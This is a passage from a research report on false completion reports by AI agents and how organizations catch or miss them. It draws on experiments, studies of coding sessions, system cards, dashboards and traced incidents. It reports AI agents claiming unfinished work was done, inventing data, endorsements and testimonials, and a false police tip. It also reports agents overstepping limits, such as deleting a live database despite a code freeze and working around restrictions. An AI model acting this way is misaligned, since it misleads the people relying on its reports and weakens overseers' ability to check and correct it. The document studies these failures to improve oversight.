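BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article on the experiment, which BCG staff helped run. The summary gives a larger effect, 18% fewer errors identified, and presents it as a result for more than 1,200 managers.

The choice of measure probably explains most of the gap between 16% and 18%. The 16% is the drop in F1, although the March draft's abstract describes it as a drop in error catching. The share of errors caught fell by 7 percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. Heil gives 17% for errors detected in the later version. An 18% drop in errors caught would fit these figures if the researchers had slightly changed the data or controls between versions, though none of the accounts mentions such a change.

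BCG's omission of the subgroup matters much more, because someone who read only its notice would conclude that naming an agent makes managers careless in every organization. The experiment found no sign of this in the organizations where most participants worked. BCG also reports that managers assigned 9 points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Those are the draft's figures for organizations that list AI agents on an org chart, so the 18% almost certainly comes from the same group. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also omits the restriction, while *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Dunham and Krass) includes it.

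Rogelberg also writes that participants with the AI employee label worried more about losing their jobs to AI. In the March draft, the label had no significant effect on that worry, which was correlated with how a company's leaders talk about AI. After being retold a few times, the findings had thus lost a qualification and a distinction between correlation and cause.

### Asking for another reviewer

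Managers who caught fewer errors also asked for more help. The extra help may make up for the difference, depending on what the second reviewer can see.

Wiles and colleagues asked managers on two occasions whether they wanted a second review. The first time, asking for one had no consequences, and 98% of a comparison group did so. The second time, managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The rate fell to 45%. The 22-point increase appears only in this second version; in the first, nearly everyone asked for a review whatever the label was.

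An office is often closer to the free version, because forwarding a document takes the sender a few seconds and leaves the work to a colleague. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that people who pass the buck create more work for somebody else. If almost everyone asks for a second review whenever it is free, a request is weak evidence that the document needs one.

Suppose instead that managers ask as often as they did with tickets at stake. With the AI tool label, they miss 63% of the errors and pass on half of the documents. With the AI employee label, they miss 70% and pass on 72%. The share of errors that both reviewers miss then depends on the second reviewer:

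| Share of remaining errors the second reviewer catches | Errors left, "AI tool" | Errors left, "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 70% |
| 20% | 57% | 60% |
| 37% | 51% | 51% |
| 60% | 44% | 40% |

The extra requests make up for the weaker first check only if the second reviewer catches at least about 37% of the remaining errors, the same share a manager caught on a first reading. That is a high rate to expect, because the first reviewer has usually removed the errors that were easiest to find. In every row, the colleagues also have 44% more documents to read.

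The calculation assumes that managers pass on good and bad reviews equally often, which probably makes the AI employee label look worse than it was. Among managers in organizations with AI agents on a chart, the label improved the match between requests and performance by about 17 percentage points. Requests rose by only slightly more than that, so most of the extra ones probably came from managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors. With tickets at stake, asking was the right choice for those managers, which doesn't fit easily with Wiles's remark to Dunham that managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road". But managers' confidence in signing off did not change significantly, so it is unclear whether they knew that they had missed more.

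The experiment didn't include the second reviews, so it can't show how many errors they would have caught. There are good reasons to doubt that they would catch 37%. A colleague who receives a budget with the manager's comments may look mainly at the comments. Both may also read less carefully because they know the other is checking the same document.

The problem is worse for a report about completed work. An error in a budget is often visible on the page, for example as a total that doesn't add up. The migration ticket, "all records copied and checked", shows no visible error. If the team lead has doubts and asks the project office for a second opinion, the result is a shared-source check, because the office reads the same five words. Unless someone opens the log or counts the records, the extra handover doesn't raise the chance of catching the false report.

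The second opinion may even make the report more persuasive, since two people have seen it and neither objected. Heil quotes the later version of the paper, which says managers find asking for a second opinion reassuring because it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". A storage engineer who finds that record has more reason to trust the migration, although nobody has looked at either database.

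Shared responsibility is also hard to assign afterwards. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, describes a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI systems fail. How people assign responsibility may depend on the role they give the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asks participants to imagine assessing loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system, and to say how responsible they are. Its title suggests that people take more responsibility when they work with AI, the opposite of what Wiles and colleagues found for AI employees. Both effects could be real, because a teammate in an imagined loan office has a different role from a subordinate on an organization chart.

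Wiles and colleagues recommend that every agent have a human owner who answers for its work, and that companies set minimum standards for review. Both measures would address the problem the researchers describe, but their experiment didn't test either.

### How project managers slant their reports

Before AI agents, executives had to judge how much to believe a project manager who said everything was on schedule. The earlier estimate that 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects are biased comes from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007).

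About 40% of reports would then be too positive, 20% too negative and 40% unslanted. A manager can benefit from exaggerating a project's difficulties, because doing so can bring more time or money and makes the manager look good if the project then goes well. An executive who marked down every report by the same amount would correct some of the optimistic ones but make the 60% that were unslanted or too negative less accurate.

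These figures describe how managers slant their reports of what they believe. Snow and Keil's earlier model separates this slanting from mistakes in the beliefs themselves, so a slanted report can be accurate if the slant happens to cancel out a mistake. The figures also depend on what project managers were willing to say about themselves.

For *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2009), Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers about their reports to senior executives. Selective reporting was related to the executive's power, the project manager's trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated. These results suggest that the same person may report candidly to one executive and selectively to another. However, a survey taken at one time cannot show whether these factors came before the selective reporting, since a project manager who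 has hidden bad news may also come to trust the executive less.

In their 2014 work on status reporting, Keil and colleagues discuss two effects that can stop bad news from having any influence. The "mum effect", which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named in 1970, is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. The "deaf effect" occurs when an executive ignores bad news that someone has reported, or carries on regardless.

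Either effect can undo progress on the other. Suppose project managers report serious trouble 60% of the time, and executives act on 70% of those reports. The company then responds to 42% of its troubled projects. If every project manager spoke up but executives still acted on only 70% of reports, the company would fail to respond to 30% of them. And if executives often ignore warnings, project managers have less reason to risk giving them.

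A company that made its agents perfectly candid would still face the deaf effect, in which managers ignore bad news. Something similar happens even without executives. In the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents often received evidence of an error and carried on. An executive who has promised a launch date has additional reasons to ignore a ticket that says "all records copied except those with format errors".

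### Which habits transfer to agents

An AI agent has no career to protect and won't be embarrassed. Fear of a powerful executive and distrust of auditors help to explain why people slant reports, but they don't apply to agents in the same way. Nor do the sanctions that keep many people honest. "There's no performance reviews for AI," Kropp told Rogelberg. A project manager caught in a lie has good reason not to repeat it, but an agent caught in a false report may produce the same one on its next run unless somebody changes the instructions, the software or the model.

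AI agents can face pressures similar to those that lead people to slant their reports. Training may have rewarded reports that looked successful. In DecepEval, Xu and colleagues' test of agents under pressure, adding rewards or threats to the instructions made false reports much more common. Some companies also give agents targets. An executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that its AI agent has a job description and performance indicators "just like anyone else". If those targets end up in the agent's instructions, the company may have recreated one of the reasons people slant their reports, without the fear of getting caught.

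Misjudgement, summarizing and omission need no motive, so these distortions remain. It is less clear whether agents also share the human habit of exaggerating problems. OverclaimBench and similar tests check for false good news, so they would miss an agent that finished its work but reported that it hadn't.

Experienced managers learn to discount optimism. If a colleague who says "90% done" is usually at 75%, the manager can add a few weeks to the plan. This works because the colleague's reports are wrong by a fairly steady amount. False reports by agents can be wrong by almost any amount. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after opening one, no sensible discount would have brought the reader close to the true number. The same discount would also have made an accurate report look doubtful if an agent had read all 240.

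It makes more sense for a manager to discount the probability that a report is true. If a closed ticket is 95% likely to be true, that may be good enough for a help page but not for a deletion. The discount has to be larger when reports are merged. If a green light depends on twelve such tickets, and false ones occur independently, the chance that all twelve are true is about 54%.

Managers can learn how reliable an agent's reports are faster than they can a person's. The same model may close thousands of tickets, so a company can check a sample against the actual systems and estimate the rate of false reports within days, while learning the habits of a new project manager might take a year. But the estimate may be out of date a few months later if the company has replaced the model or changed its instructions. It also applies only to similar work. A manager who had learned to trust GPT-5.6-Sol's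 reports about broken tools would have been badly misled by its reviews of large file collections.

In experiments and at work, people tend to rely more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI is less accurate on them. They also check less when busy or short of time. A team lead with a long queue may therefore give the least scrutiny to reports on difficult tickets, which could be the ones most likely to be false.

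Managers usually test a doubtful report from a person by asking a follow-up question. A project manager asked how the team checked the records may hesitate, mention a problem with date formats or admit that nobody has looked yet. An agent can answer the same question fluently and at once, but that answer may also be false. A manager reading the agent's report would learn more by asking for the two record counts and the command that produced them, then rerunning the command.

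## What records of deployed agents, tickets and dashboards show

Deployed agents leave evidence in chat logs, monitoring data, ticket histories and dashboards. Unlike the experimental evidence, it comes from real projects and customers. Its main weakness is that most of these records show that a report was false only after somebody has noticed.

### Developers who objected

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Most came from developers who had saved their chats in public code repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from developers who had agreed to publish theirs.

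The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and proposed 29,896 such episodes, each with supporting quotations. In a second pass it discarded almost half, for example because the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% genuine.

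The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Typically it said that a step such as an upload, test or deployment had worked when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. In more than a quarter of these cases the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often while claiming to have followed it. At most about 18% of sessions contained a false report that the developer objected to, and that figure assumes each of the 3,640 episodes came from a different session.

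The share of sessions that contained any false report could be much higher, because the study counts an episode only if the developer objected in the chat. It misses cases where the developer believed the report or quietly fixed the problem by hand. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a false report that could easily have been missed this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan about a user who gave the coding agent Claude Code 80 files to check and correct. The agent said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The user discovered this by looking closer. If the user had accepted the report, the log would have looked like a successful session.

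The number of objections to agents' reports depends on both how often the reports are false and how carefully people check them. Suppose two teams each receive 100 false reports, and one notices 60 while the other notices 20. The more careful team appears to receive three times as many false reports. Similarly, a company that tracks complaints about its agents may see the number rise when its staff start checking properly.

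Developers are also more likely to object to false reports that are easy to expose. A developer who clicks a button that doesn't work knows at once that the agent's report was wrong, but has no such quick test for a claim to have read a file. Yang and colleagues found 37% of reports unfaithful, which isn't directly comparable with the 18% because it is a share of reports, not of sessions, and includes claims that were merely unsupported. But they checked the underlying records instead of relying on complaints, and their figure is higher, as one would expect if developers miss many false reports.

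### What happened after the objection

Only 9.33% of the episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in another 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the apparent safety of these agents depends on continuous review by developers.

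That may be true, but the 91.49% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The researchers defined an episode by the developer's objection, so most resolutions were bound to come after one. If an agent noticed its own false claim and withdrew it before the developer reacted, the case would normally not appear in the data.

The same selection affects the harm recorded. In 90.50% of all episodes, including those that didn't involve false reports, the developer lost only effort and trust. About 8.5% damaged the code or another system, and the damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes. Most episodes were caught at the first stage of the cost model, by the person who had asked for the work and could see the result. The study's design excludes the false reports that got past that person, which are the ones that could do the most harm.

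Tang and colleagues also found that episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while a growing share of them involved false reports. The number of false reports could still have fallen. For example, if episodes fell from 130 to 60 per 1,000 messages and the share with false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 26 to 15 per 1,000 messages.

A change in how people use agents may explain part of both trends. Some developers work with an agent inside a code editor, and others give it larger jobs from the command line. Command-line sessions had fewer episodes per message (0.051, compared with 0.132 in editors), but a larger share of their episodes involved misreporting (26.66%, compared with 20.36%). Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, which by itself would lower the overall rate of episodes and raise the share involving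 misreporting, as the researchers observed. That share also rose within each type of session, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### What AI companies disclose about their own models

AI companies have access to far more sessions than outside researchers do, and they publish some of what they find in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known faults. As Nolan recounts, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including modifying code that didn't exist.

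OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses old conversations to estimate how a new model would behave. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply, and used an automatic grader to label the results. The new model misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same exercise. The estimate is rough because OpenAI tested many behaviours at once without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and when it checked such simulations against real traffic, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5.

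OpenAI ran a similar simulation of its employees' coding sessions and graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the low-severity behaviours.

That ranking makes sense for the acts themselves, because a false statement does not itself delete anything. But the harm from a false report depends on who relies on it later, which a grader cannot determine from the agent's session. In one of OpenAI's own examples, GPT-5.6 Sol described an equation in an internal research draft as computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had inserted the expected answer. If nobody had challenged it, other researchers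 could have used the equation as a premise.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports similar behaviour. People who tried the model before its release complained that it made confident but unsupported claims, sometimes based on data it had made up, and later retracted them. Outside testers also noticed that it did less than they had asked. A review of its training found cases where it invented the output of programs it hadn't run, or blamed a visible defect on its surroundings and declared the task done.

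The statement that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them comes from a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the card. Mythos 5 wrote that "internal reports and preliminary measurements" suggested this behaviour and that the draft had left it out. Anthropic published the review, called it broadly reasonable, and said it planned to study settings with several agents, but it did not report how often the behaviour occurs. Smyth and colleagues correctly wrote that Anthropic acknowledges the behaviour in its documentation, but they omitted the word "preliminary".

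### Why the published rates are hard to use

Anthropic measures false completion claims, which it defines as false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified. It runs about 3,200 simulated sessions for each model, in which one AI model sets up situations to test another and a third scores the result. Anthropic publishes average scores but warns that they are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose. Opus 5 did about as well as recent Claude models or better on measures of misleading users, and it was much more likely to disclose bad or lazy work.

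A manager can't use such a score to calculate the chance that a particular ticket is false. Even with the improvement, the same model can still overclaim often in difficult conditions, as it did in 59% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

The card does give a frequency for one related behaviour, seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer. Anthropic found these in fewer than 0.01% of completions when it monitored its internal use of Opus 5. In one case, the model calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question that didn't offer that answer. It guessed which option the answer key would contain, presented its guess as the result of the calculation, and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

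A rate below 0.01% of completions can still mean false reports in a much larger share of tasks, because a completion is usually a single response from the model and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. If each task takes 500 completions and one task in 20 ends with a single false report, then one completion in 10,000 (0.01%) contains a false report, but 5% of tasks do. Anthropic's figure also covers only what its monitoring flagged, and only cases at least as serious as the guessed answer. It is useful for spotting a change from one model to the next, but a company that planned its checks around 0.01% could face far more false reports than it expected.

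The problem seems to be shrinking in newer models, at least in the companies' own tests. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than previous ones to falsely claim to have completed a task. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a technology firm's guide to an earlier card, cites a test in which Claude Fable 5 summarized its code dishonestly 4.6% of the time, versus 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

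Good results in a company's tests may not carry over to its customers' work. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### How a closed ticket becomes a resolution rate

Customer support turns agents' reports into performance figures more directly than most work does. An agent marks a ticket "solved" when it classifies the request as dealt with. The ticketing system records the status and the time, and a dashboard divides the number of solved tickets by the total to give a resolution rate. Managers may use this rate to plan staffing, compare products or decide whether to give agents more work. If the software vendor charges for each resolution, the "solved" status also adds a charge to the invoice.

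The resolution rate depends on what counts as resolved. Few customers write back to confirm that a problem is fixed, so support desks commonly close a ticket as resolved if the customer hasn't replied after a few days. Some of these customers are satisfied, but others have given up, phoned instead, or not yet noticed that the problem remains.

Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive in a month. The agent closes 800 and passes 200 to human staff. Of the 800 customers whose tickets it closed, 250 confirm that the problem is solved. Another 120 reopen their tickets within two weeks, and 60 open a new ticket about the same problem. (These numbers are invented.)

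| What counts as resolved | Tickets | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closed the ticket | 800 | 80% |
| The agent closed it and the customer did not reopen it | 680 | 68% |
| The customer also did not raise the problem in a new ticket | 620 | 62% |
| The customer confirmed that the problem was solved | 250 | 25% |

If the support manager sees only the 80%, they will expect staff to handle 200 tickets a month. Staff will have 380 if they also have to handle the problems that come back, and the manager may have cut the team by then.

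Reopened tickets can even raise the reported rate. If the dashboard counts closures instead of tickets, and the agent closes the 120 reopened tickets a second time, it will have made 920 closures for 1,000 tickets, or 92%. The most recent figures also look better than they should, because a report published on the first of the month includes tickets that the agent closed the day before, which customers have had almost no time to reopen. Unless someone later recalculates the old months, presentations will use the first and most favourable figure.

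Even when a customer confirms the outcome rather than staying silent, the confirmation often depends on the agent's own message, which makes it a shared-source check. The hotel guest in Microsoft's example could not see that the request for a quiet room had never reached the booking, and could easily have thanked the agent and left.

A reopened ticket is different, because the customer has usually seen what actually happened, such as a refund that never arrived. It is a state check that the company didn't have to perform, but it comes late and covers only what customers can see and care about. The insurance customer who received a third payment extension when the limit was two had no reason to complain, so errors in a customer's favour can go unnoticed however long the company waits. A low reopening rate may also mean only that tickets are hard to reopen.

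A company that checks a sample of closed tickets against its own systems should therefore include tickets from customers who stayed silent. In the example, a check of 100 randomly chosen closures would probably find more unresolved tickets than the 15 or so that customers reopen, because some customers give up without reopening theirs.

### When every report in the count is true

The resolution rate was wrong because some of the closures it counted were false, and those tickets came back. Other performance figures are misleading even though every event they count happened, so checking the individual reports doesn't reveal the problem.

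In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, or proposed code changes accepted into its software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

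The increase seems real. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI may not account for all of it, and the researchers estimate its contribution at between a factor of 1.5 and the full 2.09.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. If agents had been inflating the count with broken work that they described as finished, one might expect this share to rise, so the fall is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts, like developers' objections, only capture defects that somebody notices. He and colleagues also warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems.

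Code review changed the most. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half of pull requests still received a human approval with no comment.

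These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. At the published rates, about 11 of every 100 pull requests were initially merged without human review. For every 100 merged initially, about 310 were merged later, roughly 99 of them without human review. The unreviewed ones were all correctly counted as merged. But a manager who had learned over the years that "merged" meant a colleague had looked at the code could no longer assume so, and the count would not have shown the change.

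Human attention has also fallen for code written without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a separate collection of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, in which reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-assisted and other code. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few very productive contributors were responsible for the gap.

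### From written code to used software

A count can also be accurate but measure the wrong stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

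| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that tracked commits would see activity rise by 180%, while one that tracked releases would see a rise of 30%, and both figures would be correct. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages such as review and release, which still depend on people and so limit the gains from faster coding. But each release may contain more improvements than before, so the smaller rise in releases doesn't necessarily mean the extra code was wasted.

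The number of new apps grew after mid-2025 in most of the four online marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the additional apps were poor or customers hadn't yet found them. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where most managers who read agents' reports would probably look for results.

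False reports and misleading measures need different fixes. If a dashboard shows 800 solved tickets and 180 of the problems come back, someone can look up the tickets and correct the figure. Verifying every commit wouldn't change a reported 180% increase in commits, so the manager would have to count something closer to the result they want, such as releases or use.

A company can count commits on the day developers make them, but it has to wait two weeks to see which tickets customers reopen and three months after an app's launch to see how many people have used it. A manager setting next month's budget will often have only the early figure.

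## Cases in which a false report was traced through an organization

In a few cases, people have worked out what an AI system said, what was true, who believed the false statement and how the mistake came to light. These cases show what happened to a single false statement, which counts of tickets and commits can't. Of six such cases, five happened while someone was testing an AI system or trying it out. The sixth, a police report that mentioned a football match that never took place, came from an organization's ordinary work.

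### A database that could be restored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to freeze the code, but on the ninth day it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent admitted the deletion but told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback and recovered the data.

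The false report was a separate failure from the deletion, which broke an instruction. If Lemkin had believed the agent's report that the records could not be recovered, he might have spent weeks rebuilding them while Replit still had them. Because the report was false bad news, a habit of doubting an agent's good news would not have protected him.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund, said the company was separating development databases from live ones, and pointed out that its backups could restore a whole project in one click. The agent had therefore misinformed a customer about its own maker's product. There was no handover, and one attempted restore exposed the mistake.

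*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases of the more familiar kind of false report, in which an agent said it had completed a task but the state of the system contradicted it. The researchers gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of a computer for two weeks. One agent agreed to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it erased its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

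The person who had asked for the deletion had no access to that mailbox and had to rely on the agent's report, like the airline customer in Advani's example. Checking the agent's computer would not have exposed the false report, because the local copy had disappeared. A state check works only if it examines the system where the change was supposed to happen, which in this case was the mail server.

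### Inventions stored as memories

In June 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI, a company staffed almost entirely by AI agents, to see how they would cope. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, writes that Ash, the agent in charge of technology, once reported in detail that mobile performance was up 40%, although nobody had done any development work.

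In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff says that agents would phone unprompted to claim they had done something that day when they had not. He estimates that they made up about 10% of what they told him, based on his impression from running the company rather than a count.

These reports had a short route to the only human executive, but they also entered the agents' own memory. According to Rock-Torcivia, an invention was stored permanently as fact in an agent's memory, and the agent later recalled it as true. Such an agent keeps little between sessions except notes that the surrounding software stores and puts back into its prompt. A note that performance rose 40% looks the same whether the agent measured the rise or made it up. This is uncertainty absorption within a single agent, because its later sessions receive the conclusion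 without any evidence.

A modest error rate becomes more serious when an agent stores notes and reuses them. If a tenth of its notes are false and it draws on five at random for a progress report, the chance that at least one of the five is false is about 41%. Asking the agent to confirm a false claim a week later wouldn't help, because it would consult the same note and give the same answer.

The agents also forgot things that had happened, so the company's records could omit real events as well as include invented ones. Agents assigned tasks to a human intern and forgot that they had. One agent fired the intern by voicemail, then wrote to her as if she still worked there.

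Whether anyone caught a false claim depended heavily on who heard it. Kyle, the agent that served as chief executive, claimed that the company had secured a seven-figure investment. Ratliff knew that it hadn't raised any money. But Kyle was also pitching to investors, and an investor who heard the claim wouldn't have known it was false.

The false reports mainly took up Ratliff's time, because he constantly had to verify whether work was real. There is no record of a customer or investor acting on one. The agents could also act quickly on a mistaken premise. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they took him seriously and exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours planning it, using up $30 of credit before he shut them down.

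### A refusal that became an endorsement

HurumoAI's agents mostly misled their own boss. In the AI Village, a project in which several agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals on the internet, false claims passed from one agent to others and then to outside organizations. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reconstructs how the claims spread from the agents' emails, reasoning and memory files.

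The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people were eligible for benefits, and four Claude models set out to promote it to charities. Only Heifer International replied. One of its representatives wrote to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

Opus 4.1 interpreted Heifer's refusal correctly, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The agents then exaggerated the claim over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool. It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested the loading speed, although another agent, o3, had done that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted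 the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually described Heifer as "deploying globally".

Opus 4.1 had less excuse than the others because its memory file, which the software included in every prompt, contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. It had the evidence against the claim each time it wrote an email, much as the agents did in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive and suggests that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

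Another campaign suggests that the agents could have made false claims without the handover from Sonnet 4.5 to the rest of the team. When they promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts, no agent had supplied a misleading premise, but most of the Claude models were inventing users after about five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organizations had deployed the game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Repeatedly trying to persuade people seems to have been enough to produce exaggeration. The handover contributed a specific story about Heifer, which several agents then told.

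Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, all of them truthful. The Claude models often started accurately too, so seven emails are too few to show that Gemini would have stayed accurate.

The agents' invented endorsements reached few people, mainly because the agents had also made up most of the email addresses. They tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and only a few dozen arrived. Tekofsky describes no charity that acted on the claims. The project's staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

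Other false reports in the Village were discovered when someone checked for what they described. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online store, until a fan wrote to point out that it had done neither. While o3 was leading the organization of an event, viewers encouraged the agents to vote on its leadership. o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 checked them and found 9 of 13 against o3, which then gave up the position. Although Sonnet 3.7 reported its own work unreliably, it could still correct another agent when it had the votes to check.

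### A made-up tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October along with other incidents, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page described the murder and included a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank.

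The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The tip was a false statement about what its sender had witnessed, not about a completed task. That distinction made no difference to the police department, because nothing on the form showed that the witness was a program.

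The police did not act on the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about it until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. As a result, no detective went looking for a suspect, but marking a message as spam is different from recognizing that it is false. If the filter reacted to the empty contact fields, it would also have marked as spam a true tip from a frightened witness who left them blank.

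Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and by most accounts told the police on 7 October, though a note in its own report gives 8 October, the day it met them. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The criticism had some merit even though the filter had worked, because for 81 days nobody at the department knew its records contained an invented tip. If an investigator had come across the tip in that time, nobody there could have corrected it.

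The correction required a technical review at Anthropic, a search of the tip records and meetings between the two. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. The tip can't account for all of this work, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers models that ran commands on other people's servers and worked around restrictions to reach data. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

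News coverage of the incident also introduced an error. Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House on cases involving government agencies, but bdnews24.com's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays a BBC report, lists the White House among the organizations affected.

### A football match that never took place

The first filter stopped the false tip, but a false answer from another AI system spread much further, reaching a British police force and, through it, a city's safety advisers.

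On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham. No visiting fans attended because the city's safety advisory group had recommended on 16 October that they receive no tickets, an option West Midlands Police had favoured. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the force to set out its intelligence in writing. The force's report, delivered for a meeting on 24 October, stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

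A police force's statement referred to a match that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, writes that an interviewee from the force traced the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

Copilot was answering a question, not reporting on its own work, so this was not a false report by an agent. The case is still useful because investigators examined the whole chain of decisions. Cooke's team received about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and reviewed recordings of the meetings, and a parliamentary committee held its own inquiry.

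The statement went from the search into a report by the silver commander, the officer responsible for the operational plan, and the most senior level of the force approved the report. The force had an intelligence structure for validating such material, but not everything in the report had gone through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. Checking an old fixture list would have exposed the error.

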